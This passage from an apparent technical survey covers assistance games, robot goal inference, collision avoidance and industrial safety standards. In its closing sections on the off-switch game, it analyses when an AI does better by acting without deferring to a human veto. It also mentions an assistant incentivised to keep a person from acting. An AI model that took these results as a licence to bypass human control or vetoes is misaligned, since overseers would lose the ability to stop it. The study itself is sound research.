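Here $b_H$ is what the modelled person believes about the state of the bench, since they cannot see all of it. A temperature of *T* = 0.5 corresponds to β = 2, measured in repair points. From this step on, the person no longer controls the robot. They choose their own action and expect the robot to act sensibly but not entirely predictably.

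The next step is to write this behaviour as a *finite-state controller*, a kind of flow chart. Each node holds a probability for each action the person might take. The arrow to the next node depends on what the person did and what they then saw. One node might stand for someone at the toolbox who usually picks up a part but sometimes walks off without it. The program starts with one node and keeps extending the chart where the person is most likely to go and has most to gain. It reuses an existing node if the person's belief would be nearly the same as at that node, and stops adding nodes when it reaches a fixed number.

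The researchers merge the two charts, one for "left first" and one for "right first", into a single chart with a random starting point, so the modelled person begins in each half with probability 0.5. The robot's hidden state then consists of the state of the bench and the person's current node. Each node belongs to one objective, so when the robot infers the person's node, it also infers what they want. Solving this last POMDP gives the robot its policy.

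The finished policy looks sensible. With *T* = 0.3, the robot goes to the left device while the person is still collecting a part. The robot stays there if the person approaches, but crosses to the right device if the person heads that way. While the person fetches the second part, the robot services the third device.

The temperature is fixed in advance and is the same for both charts, so the robot infers the person's goal but not how careful they are. The method does not require this, because the planner accepts any collection of charts with a probability for each. It could also merge charts for careful and careless people, as in the earlier tables of goals and values of β, but You et al. did not test such a mixture.

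### How the planner did

The researchers tested each robot against 150 simulated people. A third preferred the left device, a third preferred the right, and a third had random preferences. The simulated people behaved fairly erratically. For comparison, one robot followed its half of a joint plan agreed in advance. Others used the best response to a single fixed policy for each objective, and the table averages the results of 50 of these. The figures for simulated people are from the group with random preferences.

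| Robot's plan | Success with simulated people | Average points with simulated people | Success with ten real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a pre-agreed joint plan | 0% | −58.7 | – |
| Response to one fixed policy per objective | 3% | −173.3 | – |
| Noisy model, *T* = 0 | 14% | −144.7 | 16% |
| Noisy model, *T* = 0.3 | 79% | −0.9 | 81% |
| Noisy model, *T* = 0.5 | 87% | 9.8 | 75% |

Even at *T* = 0, the modelled person is not completely predictable, because two actions are often equally good. With two such actions at each of five steps, there are 32 ways to do the job well. But this variety makes little difference, and the large improvement comes only when the model also includes suboptimal actions.

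A noisier model needs a larger chart, because more actions branch off at each node. With *T* = 0.5 and at most 200 nodes for each objective, the robot succeeded with 90% of the simulated people who preferred the right device but only 16% of those who preferred the left. Jobs that start on the left take longer, and the chart ran out of nodes before reaching their end. Raising the limit from 200 nodes to 400 and then 600 increased the success rate for people with random preferences from 53% to 83% and then 87%. Making the modelled person more erratic without allowing more nodes can therefore make the robot perform worse.

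### Why the noisier model lost its lead

The planner with *T* = 0.5 was the best with simulated people but only second best with real ones, most likely because the researchers also generated the simulated people with *T* = 0.5. The simulated people therefore behaved much as that planner's model predicted, but were less careful than the model with *T* = 0.3 predicted.

The real players had no reason to match either model, since they could see the whole board, unlike the modelled person, and nobody had told them how many points each action deducted. You et al. conclude that *T* = 0.3 probably described them better. They also suggest that a robot that expects too many mistakes may seem indecisive, because it keeps considering explanations that a more confident robot would have dropped.

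The difference is only about five rounds out of 80, and the players' opinions don't settle which robot is better. Six of the ten players preferred the robot with *T* = 0.3 and four preferred the one with *T* = 0.5, but they judged that both adapted to them equally well. The robot with *T* = 0 was clearly worse. Three players never finished the job with it, nobody finished the job more than three times in eight rounds, and nobody chose it as their favourite.

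### Best on average or best in the worst case

You et al. use "robust" to describe a policy that does best on average over the goals and ways of behaving in their model. In other fields, "robust" often means that a plan does as well as possible in the worst case. These two criteria can lead the robot to make different choices at the bench.

A worst-case planner picks the choice whose lowest possible score is highest. The lowest score is −15 for the left part and 4 for the tool, so the planner fetches the tool as long as there is any chance that the person wants the right device first. If that chance is only 1%, fetching the left part would earn 9.75 points on average, so the planner gives up nearly 6 points to avoid a 1% risk of scoring −15.

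An average-case planner accepts such mistakes, and its score depends on its probabilities being right. The robot that fetched the left part had a belief of 0.88 and valued that choice at 7 points. If the person's carefulness was really as uncertain as the other robot assumed, the correct belief was 0.70. Fetching the left part then earns only 2.5 points on average, and the tool would have been the better choice.

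An average can also hide a group of people whom the robot serves badly. The planner with 200 nodes and *T* = 0.5 succeeds 53% of the time on average, but it would succeed about one time in six for someone who always wants the left device first. A designer can at least check for this by reporting results separately for each goal, as You and colleagues do.

Planning for the worst case is hard to apply to the person's behaviour. A person might never pick up a part, and no robot could repair anything with them. If the planner had to consider such a person, every plan would fail in the worst case, leaving little basis for choosing one plan over another. The designer would have to decide which kinds of behaviour to rule out, and that decision is as much a judgement about people as assigning probabilities is.

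### The cost of planning

All of this planning happens before the job starts. On a laptop, it took 101 seconds for *T* = 0, 2,280 seconds for *T* = 0.3 and 6,465 seconds (about an hour and three quarters) for *T* = 0.5. In the longest case, building the charts of the person's behaviour took 95% of the time and solving the robot's POMDP took 105 seconds. A larger grid would take longer, because the number of states grows with the square of the number of cells.

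Adding more detail about the person makes the problem larger still. In *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications*, Yusuf, Nasir and Khan (2026) include the person's mood and motivation in the hidden state. Their model also includes the assigned task, what the person is doing and what the robot is doing. With *n* possibilities for each of these three, the model has 36*n*³ states, or 36,000 when *n* is ten. They have tried it only in simulation.

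### AssistanceZero

A planner that lists every goal cannot handle a task such as building a house, which has too many possible designs. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied this task in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. An assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks with ten types of block (including air), which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 actions. The pair earns a point for each correct change to a block and loses one for each incorrect change.

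Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the person, which turns the assistance game into a POMDP for the assistant alone. They then trained the assistant with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely if they have led to higher rewards. The assistant mostly learned to do nothing. The shared reward depends on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, so it is a noisy measure of whether the assistant helped. Most blocks the assistant places early in training are also wrong, so it learns most readily to stop placing them. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could give an assistant a reason to keep the person from acting.

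Their own method separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules of its game, whereas the assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks will earn a point. The network therefore learns to predict both from everything that has happened so far. Before each action, the assistant runs a number of imagined continuations:

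1. It picks an action for itself, favouring those that have done well in the search or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's prediction.
3. It works out what the building would look like and estimates the reward.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation that is new to the search. The network estimates the value of that situation, and the assistant uses the result to update its scores for the actions that led there.

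The estimated reward in step 3 is an average over goals:

$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h').$$

Here *h* is the history so far and *h′* is *h* plus the two new actions. The goal prediction therefore changes during the search as the imagined person acts. This lets the assistant consider what it would learn by waiting, which hindsight optimisation cannot do.

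The sum has too many terms to calculate directly, so the network gives a probability for each type of block at each location instead of for each house. These probabilities are enough to estimate the reward, because whether a block earns a point depends only on its own location. A task whose parts have to fit together would be harder to break up this way.

The researchers tested the assistants on houses not used in training, with a simulated person trained to imitate human players.

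| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during play | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

After training, the assistant did as well without the search, so the network had already learned what the search could add. Memory mattered much more, since in a separate test an assistant whose network could not remember earlier steps contributed nothing to the house. It could see the half-built house but could not use the sequence of the person's actions to work out the rest.

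### Which model of the person to train with

An assistant trained with one simulated person may not suit a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, nine of them with a human helper. Two models were trained to build well without the recordings, one of them with added noise meant to approximate the Boltzmann model. Three were trained to imitate the recorded behaviour, and three used the imitated behaviour to guide a search for good actions, a method called piKL.

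The models that only maximised reward predicted people's actions very badly. They also worked too fast, finishing at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for the human players. The best copying model predicted individual actions well but finished only 41%, because small errors built up over a session. The piKL model trained on all the recordings predicted actions almost as well as the best copying model and finished 75%.

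The assistants showed the same pattern when the researchers tested each one with all eight models. Those trained with a reward-only person did worst, and those trained with piKL did best. This is evidence against using the Boltzmann model for long jobs, but perhaps weaker evidence than it seems. The Boltzmann-like builder was much quicker than people, so its β was in effect too high, and the researchers report only one noise level for it. The piKL model is also limited because it plans as if the assistant will do nothing.

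### AssistanceZero with real players

Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once each with AssistanceZero, an expert human player and a second AI assistant, in an order that varied between participants. The second assistant had first learned to predict builders' actions and then to imitate a human helper, much as language models learn first from text and then from example answers. Nobody told the participants which assistant they had.

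People placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

These results show that planning under uncertainty about the goal is practical for far more goals than anyone could list. They are weaker evidence that it would work for a robot at a workbench. A wrong block loses the assistant one point and is quick to remove, whereas a wrongly fitted part may ruin a device. The assistant also can't hurt anyone by bumping into them. And it trained for thousands of simulated hours on houses similar to those in the test, which a workshop could match only with a good simulator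 of its own jobs.

### Work since AssistanceZero

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, deal with the cost of inferring the goal while the person is acting. They train a language model that also takes images to read what a person has done and write out several possible goals, each with a probability. The training data do not include the person's true goal. Instead, the model earns a reward based on how well its guesses explain the person's actions:

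$$\sum_i q_i \log\big[P(\text{actions} \mid \theta_i)\,P(\theta_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that it gives to goal $\theta_i$. For a given list of goals, this is highest when each probability is proportional to the goal's prior times the likelihood of the actions, which is exactly Bayes' rule. At the bench, after one step left with β = 2, a belief of 0.88 scores −0.69. A belief of 0.50 scores −1.12, and complete certainty in "left first" scores −0.82. Training thus discourages both hesitation and overconfidence.

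A planner or another language model calculates the likelihoods during training, and the trained model then produces its guesses in a single pass. Zhang and colleagues report that this model was faster and more accurate than methods that do the full calculation each time, in grid and household simulations, and that it helped human users in real time.

Their formula for choosing the helper's action is less convincing. It takes the action that would suit each goal and averages these actions, weighted by the probability of each goal. At the bench, a helper who knew the goal would fetch one of the two parts, never the tool. If the robot believed with probability 0.70 that the person needed the left part and followed the formula literally, it would fetch the left part 70% of the time and the right part 30% of the time, and lose about half a point on average. Hindsight optimisation averages the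 values of the actions instead, so the robot would fetch the tool and earn 4 points.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that their method gives the best possible teamwork, but only in action-separable games with players who choose perfectly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker guarantee for a simple game that is played over many rounds and doesn't have to be action-separable. In each round the person has a goal, which may differ from the last one, and takes one action. The assistant sees the action but not the goal and responds, and both receive the same reward. A pair of policies says what the person does for each goal and how the assistant responds to each action. Even with only two goals and seven actions for each player, there are 7⁹ such pairs, or about 40 million.

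The researchers give fast algorithms for the person and the assistant which, over many rounds, earn on average at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about the limits of computation is false. This limit applies to the hardest games of this kind, so it does not rule out a better result on tasks with more structure, such as building houses.

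The guarantee also requires the person to follow an algorithm that computes a joint plan from past goals and carries out the person's half. The proof relies on this plan changing rarely, so that the assistant has time to adapt after each change. A real colleague won't run the algorithm and might change habits more often than the proof allows.

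## Keeping the robot from hitting the person

A robot that wrongly predicts where a person's arm will be can hurt them, so it needs to know where the person may be over the next few seconds. It can predict this from its belief about the goal and β, but the prediction is only as good as its model of the person. Alternatively, it can ignore that belief and allow for every movement a person could physically make, but this may leave the robot with no safe path.

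### From a belief to a map

The robot starts from the person's present position $x_t$ and calculates the probability of each position one step later:

$$P(x_{t+1}) = \sum_{\theta,\beta} b(\theta,\beta)\sum_a P(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a)\,P(a\mid x_t,\theta,\beta).$$

The weighted sum that predicts the person's next action also predicts the position that action leads to. Repeating the calculation from each new position gives, for every later moment, an *occupancy map* of how likely the person is to be in each place.

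Suppose the person at the bench has taken three steps, and the robot considers the same four pairs of goal and β. The table shows where the robot expects the person to be after two more steps.

| Steps so far | Two steps further left | Same place as now | Two steps further right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left, left | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Left, right, left | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

If the person takes one step right, the belief in "left first" falls from 0.94 to 0.70 and the probability of β = 0.5 rises from 0.30 to 0.69. Both changes spread the person's predicted positions over a wider area of the map. If the planner avoids any place where the probability of a collision is 0.1 or more, the robot may use the space on the right before the step but not after it.

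If the person's goal is missing from the list, the map usually spreads too, because β falls, and the robot then keeps farther away. But if the person's movements happen to fit a listed goal, the map stays narrow and may be in the wrong place.

### A drone that allows for its own errors

The method goes back to Fisac and colleagues, whose drone updates β as it watches someone walk. Their planner uses a simple model that ignores inertia and wind, so the real drone never follows the planned path exactly. An earlier method called FaSTrack calculates, before the flight, a box around the planned position that the drone will not leave as long as disturbances stay within assumed limits. The planner takes the 30-centimetre square around the person that the drone must not enter, enlarges it by the size of the box, and adds up the probability that the person is close enough for a collision. Given the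 map, the probability of a collision at that moment can't be higher than this total.

The planner rejects any point on the path where this figure exceeds 1%. But it checks each moment separately, and the probability of a collision somewhere along the path can be higher than at any one moment. A path with ten moments at 0.9% each would pass, although the overall probability could be anything from 0.9% to 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic. They argue that constant replanning compensates for it, because the drone can abandon a path as the risk rises.

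Their certificate therefore covers the drone's worst-case errors, but it covers the person's movements only as well as the model predicts them. It also assumes that the drone has the person's exact position and that the person doesn't react to the drone. The flight is safer than calculated if the person avoids the drone, but it may not be if they jump back in surprise.

To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone crossed the same room. They compared a drone that inferred β with one that fixed it at 0.05 and one that fixed it at 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people walked round a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model, the drone that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance. Both of the others came closer, even the one fixed at 0.05, whose predictions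 were always uncertain, and both took longer to arrive. When people headed for a goal that was not on the list, all three kept similar distances, but inferring β saved several seconds. Because the walks were recordings, nobody could react to the drone. The researchers also flew a small real drone around a walking person but gave no measurements from that flight.

### Faster maps and more people

Calculating the map for every possible position is slow, and Lu and colleagues note that earlier robots of this kind had to move slowly and dealt with at most two people. Their method replaces the full calculation with 8,192 *particles*, each an imagined copy of the person. It draws a goal and a β for each particle from the belief, then repeatedly picks the particle's next movement with the Boltzmann formula. The smoothed share of particles in each cell is the probability that the person will be there.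 The particles don't affect each other, so a graphics processor can move them all at once.

With one person and ten goals, predicting ten steps ahead took 0.008 seconds on a graphics processor. Compiled code on an ordinary processor took 0.229 seconds, about 29 times as long. The researchers report a speed-up of 300 times, but that compares the graphics processor with uncompiled Python on the ordinary one. The smaller gain is still useful, because a person and a robot walking toward each other can close a quarter of a metre in a tenth of a second.

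The planner adds a penalty of 1,000 to any point on a path where the collision probability reaches 0.1, ten times the limit for the drone. The penalty strongly discourages such paths but doesn't forbid them. If the planner finds no free path within its time limit of 0.1 seconds, the robot keeps following its previous path, which is risky in a crowd.

The team tried the system on a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, where people walked between randomly chosen goals. With five people, it made 11 predictions per second and the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. With two people, fewer goals and a different planner, it made 45 predictions per second and the robot reached 1.1 metres per second. There were some near misses, which the researchers blame on tracking errors and on people not behaving as modelled. People often changed course because of the robot, which the model leaves out.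 The system also had no equivalent of the drone's error box. The tests show that the method runs in real time, but not how much safer it is, because the researchers did not count the near misses or compare the robot with a slower one.

Crowds caused two further problems. The robot combines the maps by taking the highest probability in each cell, which understates the risk. If two people each have a probability of 0.08 of entering a cell, the robot records 0.08 and may go there, but the probability that at least one of them will enter is about 0.15 if they move independently. The robot was also too cautious at first, because the predictions filled most of the free space. To free up space, the researchers ruled out fast movements for anyone who was standing still, which assumes that nobody will suddenly set off.

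Replanning constantly can make a robot's plans worse, even when prediction is fast. In *A Task-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Task-Motion Planner for Safe Human-Robot Cooperation*, Liu, de Winter and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm that picks up blocks at a table shared with a person. The more often it replanned, the longer its paths became and the more often planning failed, because each plan was rushed and the arm kept changing direction. Checking whether a position was free took only 25 millionths of a second, so the team made the robot check its path constantly and replan only when something blocked it.

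### Every place the person could reach

The opposite approach is to avoid the person's *forward reachable set*, which is every position they could reach. This requires only a limit on how fast people move, not a belief about their goals. But the set grows quickly. Lu and colleagues predict three seconds ahead, and in that time someone moving at 1.6 metres per second can travel 4.8 metres. If that person starts in the middle of the researchers' room, the set reaches both end walls and leaves only the corners free. A robot that had to avoid the whole set would stop, even if the person was standing still.

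In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019), at each step the robot rules out any movement by the person that is very unlikely under its current belief and treats the rest as equally possible. It then works out every position the person could reach with the remaining movements, updating its belief along each imagined route.

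A reachable set with a probability threshold for each step handles one kind of missing goal better than a probability map does. In one example, the robot thinks a person is walking to one of two goals, but the person walks straight between them. If each step straight ahead has a probability of 0.3, five in a row have a probability of only about 0.002, so a robot using a probability map may plan to drive through the place where those steps lead. In simulation, this robot hit the person. With a threshold of 0.2 for each step, the reachable set would still include that place, and a robot using such a set went around the person safely. Tests with a real wheeled robot and one participant gave the same result.

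If every movement the person is at least moderately likely to make passes the threshold under the robot's belief, the set is guaranteed to contain every place those movements can lead to, even if the robot's exact probabilities are wrong. This condition can fail. For example, a robot at the bench that assumes β = 2 and has seen the person take three steps to the left gives a step to the right a probability of 0.12. A threshold of 0.1 keeps that step, but a threshold of 0.2 removes it even though the person can still take it.

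The same calculation can show how long a robot should stay cautious. In another example, the robot starts with a probability of 0.1 that a person is walking straight ahead rather than wandering at random. If the person is walking straight, the probability takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to reach 0.9, depending on how clear their movements are. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the robot should guard against both kinds of behaviour for the full 11.2 seconds.

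### The distance rule in factories

Full worst-case planning becomes practical if the robot looks only a short time ahead. A robot that can stop in less than half a second doesn't need a path that stays clear for three seconds. *Speed and separation monitoring* applies this idea by requiring the robot to move slowly enough to stop before it and the person could make contact.

The rule is part of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot applications. ISO (2025) published the second edition in February 2025. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2011 edition did not deal with collaborative robots, so a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, was published in 2016 to cover them. The new edition includes most of that specification. The new edition's method for calculating the separation distance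 is in Annex L, which anyone claiming to meet the standard must follow. The standard applies to workplaces closed to the public, so it doesn't cover a robot in a shop. It also doesn't cover how an arm on a mobile base drives around, so a bench robot on wheels would need other rules for driving between the devices.

The distance has to cover how far the person can move until the robot has stopped, how far the robot moves before its brakes act, how far it moves while braking, and a margin for errors. For steady braking, this is equivalent to the formula given by Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*:

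$$S = v_h(t_r+t_b) + v_r t_r + \tfrac{1}{2}v_r t_b + C.$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $t_r$ is the reaction time, $t_b$ is the braking time and *C* is the margin. Suppose the person approaches at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves toward them at 1 metre per second. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, and the margin is 0.1 metres. Then

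$$S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.99 \text{ metres}.$$

Nearly two-thirds of this distance is the person's own movement. If the robot slows to half speed, it stops sooner and needs only 0.59 metres. At 0.26 metres, it must already have stopped.

The formula doesn't include θ or β. It uses only the current distance, the robot's stopping performance and a limit on the person's speed, so the rule works equally well whether the robot's belief about the goal is right, wrong or evenly split. A planner that gives the wrong goal a high probability can still send the robot to the wrong device, but the distance rule slows or stops the robot before it hits the person. This removes most of the danger of using one prediction for both helping and avoiding collisions. The goal then mainly affects how often the robot has to stop.

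The rule still relies on assumptions about the person and the machine. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that another standard, ISO 13855, uses speeds of 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. At 2 metres per second, the distance at the bench rises to 1.15 metres. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8 metres per second because its workspace is small. That speed would reduce the distance to 0.67 metres.

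Brakes and sensors also change with wear, heat, load and dirt. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which the reaction time grows by 0.06 seconds, the brakes weaken and the sensors become less accurate. The required distance between the robot and the person rises from about 1.9 to 2.86 metres, so a person standing 2 metres away is then too close.

### What the distance rule costs

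At the bench, the person and robot have to work on each device together, probably less than a metre apart, so the distance rule would keep the robot slow or motionless for much of the repair. The standard offers an alternative called *power and force limiting*, which allows contact if it is too weak to injure. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) shows that the force limit also limits the robot's speed, by an amount that depends on the moving masses and the part of the body the robot might touch. The robot doesn't need to know the person's goal to apply this limit either. It could use the distance rule while crossing the bench and the force limit when working beside the person.

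In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) measured how much the distance rule can slow a robot down. In just over four hours of simulated work near recorded human movements, an arm that followed the usual rule ran at 15% of its planned speed on average and finished 41 laps of its task. An arm with a second controller, which used the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person and arm would come while the arm was stopping, finished 994 laps. Some of that gain probably came from swerving round the person, which the first arm could not do, and the second arm strayed a long way from its intended path. Its controller's predictions also relied on the person's acceleration staying constant while the arm braked.

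Bajrami and colleagues looked for a way to save time without making the safety system depend on predictions. In the factory cells they studied, a laser scanner stops the robot when anyone enters a fixed zone. With a smaller zone, people passing by stop the robot less often, but it must move more slowly or brake harder. The researchers recorded where people walked over several shifts and replayed the recordings with different zones to find the one that wasted the least time.

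In one cell, the safety distance fell from 1.74 to 1.44 metres, and productivity rose by 9% on average across two cells. A safety engineer reviews each proposed zone, which must still satisfy the distance formula. An error in tracking people can therefore make the robot less productive but not less safe. Even so, the team could not find a third company to try the method, partly because changing an approved zone means repeating the risk assessment.

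### Guarantees from recorded movements

*Conformal prediction* lets a robot use predictions and still have a guarantee. It measures how wrong a model was on recorded cases that it did not learn from, rather than trusting the model's own probabilities. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a neural network that predicts the positions of 13 body joints up to 0.4 seconds ahead. For each joint, the network also estimates how uncertain its prediction is. The researchers divide the actual error by this estimate and find the ratio that 99.99% of the recorded cases do not exceed. If the ratio were 6 and the estimate 2 centimetres, the robot would treat a sphere of radius 12 centimetres as occupied.

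On average, a new position then falls outside its sphere at most once in 10,000 times, however poor the network is, though a worse network needs bigger spheres. The guarantee applies separately to each joint at each moment, and a rate this low requires at least 9,999 recorded cases.

The spheres go into a safety check called SARA shield. Before each small movement, the robot plans an emergency stop to follow it. It makes the movement only if neither the movement nor the stop would enter space the person might occupy. Otherwise it follows the last plan that passed the check, which also ends in a stop. The next table compares several ways of predicting that space. Its last column gives an upper limit, with 99.999% confidence, on the rate of dangerous failures in a simulated workplace.

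| Prediction | Typical volume to avoid | Joint positions missed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any movement up to 2 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 5 in a million | 0.16 in a million |
| Conformal, a ratio for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 160 in a million | 0.95 in a million |
| Conformal, one ratio for the whole movement | 0.413 m³ | 1 in a million | 0.02 in a million |
| Network's own estimates, uncorrected | 0.011 m³ | 6,800 in a million | 16,100 in a million |

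The main version needs 7.6 times less space than the speed limit does. It just meets the usual requirement for collaborative robots, which is fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The last row shows why a robot shouldn't rely on a network's own estimate of its uncertainty.

The simulated person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour, but someone at a shared bench might be there almost all the time. If the risk grows in proportion, the limit would be about 25 failures in a million hours, far more than the requirement allows. Thumm and colleagues also say that certification requires both a low failure rate and safeguards that their system doesn't have, such as backup hardware.

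The guarantee holds only if new movements are *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, which roughly means that the new movements could just as well have been among the recordings. The researchers set the ratios using half the recordings of one person and tested them on another. The predictions missed 1.6 positions in 10,000 rather than the intended 1, perhaps because the two people moved differently. A tired worker, or one carrying a long part, might differ more. The recorded people were also not working with this robot, so the recordings don't include how someone would move in response to it.

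The system checks whether each camera image and each movement resembles what the network has seen before. If not, it briefly reuses its previous prediction. This reduced interruptions by 24%, but the 99.99% guarantee does not cover these reused predictions. The researchers also excluded test movements faster than 2 metres per second, so neither the conformal spheres nor the speed limit accounts for someone who lunges to catch a falling part.

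## When letting the person decide is better than acting

A robot that avoids all contact with people can still fetch the wrong part. It could prevent some of these mistakes by proposing each trip and letting the person reject it. But a proposal takes time and the person may give the wrong answer, so the robot needs a way to decide when to ask.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this decision as a small game. The robot is considering one action, worth *U* to the person. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and wait. If it proposes, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The paper examines when a machine has a reason to leave its off switch working, so acting at once represents any way of bypassing the person's control.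 The same structure applies when a person can veto a robot's action at a workbench, though less is at stake.

### Why deferring can be the best choice

Suppose the person vetoes the action whenever *U* is negative and never otherwise. If the robot defers, the outcome is worth *U* when *U* is positive and zero when it is not, which is max(*U*, 0). This is never less than *U* and never less than zero, so the same holds for the averages:

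$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big).$$

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of acting and doing nothing. The difference between them is

$$\Delta = \min\big(\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\; \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\big).$$

The first term is the average benefit the robot would give up by doing nothing, and the second is the average harm it would do by acting. If the robot assigns some probability to both benefit and harm, both terms are positive and deferring is strictly better. This is true even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, although deferring then gains it very little.

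The proof assumes that the robot is uncertain whether the action is good, that the person knows whether it is good and vetoes it only if it isn't, and that deferring does not itself make the outcome worse.

The trip to the stores shows what happens without the last two. Leave out the shared tool, so that the robot either fetches the left part, which still earns 10 points or loses 15, or stays where it is. A veto leaves the score at 0, and consulting the person costs 1 point. If *b* is the robot's belief in "left first" and the person judges correctly with probability *q*, deferring is worth

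$$10\,b\,q - 15\,(1-b)(1-q) - 1,$$

and acting is worth 25*b* − 15, as before.

| Belief in "left first" | Act at once | Defer to a faultless person | Defer to a person who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.90 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| 0.98 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 6.8 |

When the robot's belief that it has chosen the right part is 0.9, deferring to a faultless person saves it 1.5 points on average, slightly more than the penalty for consulting them. A person who is wrong one time in five also vetoes a fifth of the good trips, which loses 1.8 points, so the robot does better by acting. At 0.7, the robot would often fetch the wrong part, so deferring is better with either person. At 0.98, it should act even if the person never errs.

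The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the person has to be before deferring to them is better than acting. If the robot's confidence is 0.7, the person has to be right more than 70% of the time. If it is 0.9, they have to be right more than 95% of the time.

### When the person makes mistakes

A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing by asking. A person who never makes mistakes would choose what the robot would have chosen anyway, and one who does might stop a good action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

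For cases in between, they assume that the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If π(*U*) is the probability that the person approves an action worth *U*, the advantage of deferring is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here π′ is how quickly the probability of approval rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore worth more when the robot is uncertain and the person's answer depends strongly on the action's value. If the person answers at random, π′ is zero and *P*(*C*) is one half, so the robot loses |μ|/2 by asking.

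The researchers model the person's errors with the Boltzmann formula, which makes serious errors extremely rare. With β = 2 measured in repair points, as in the noisiest planner in You et al., the person would approve the wrong part less than once in a trillion proposals. A 20% error rate would have to come from something else, such as mishearing the question or answering without looking up.

Even a low rate of such errors can make acting better than deferring. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers an assistant that may book a hotel for someone. It believes the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. On average, booking at once is worth 40, and deferring to a person who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of the person's answers are misleading, booking at once is better.

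Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. Suppose the robot at the bench has a belief of 0.9 and proposes the left part to someone who is right 80% of the time. A veto lowers its belief to 0.69, but fetching the part is still worth 2.3 points, so a robot that treated the veto only as evidence would fetch it anyway. If the belief started at 0.7, a veto would lower it to 0.37 and the robot would stay where it is. Free information can't make an expected-reward maximiser's decisions worse on average if it updates correctly, but a binding veto can, because the robot has to obey it even when acting still has the higher expected reward.

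### When the person lacks information

A person who reasons perfectly may still veto the wrong actions. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant with code for deleting files that suits either an old operating system or a new one. The assistant knows which system the code suits, but only the person knows which one the computer runs. All four combinations of code and system are equally likely.

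Old code earns 3 points on the old system but fails on the new one and loses 1. New code earns 5 points on the new system but crashes the old one and loses 5. If the assistant always asks before running code, the person approves only on the new system, and the average across the four combinations is 1 point. If the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, because old code then runs on old systems, where it works but the person would have refused it.

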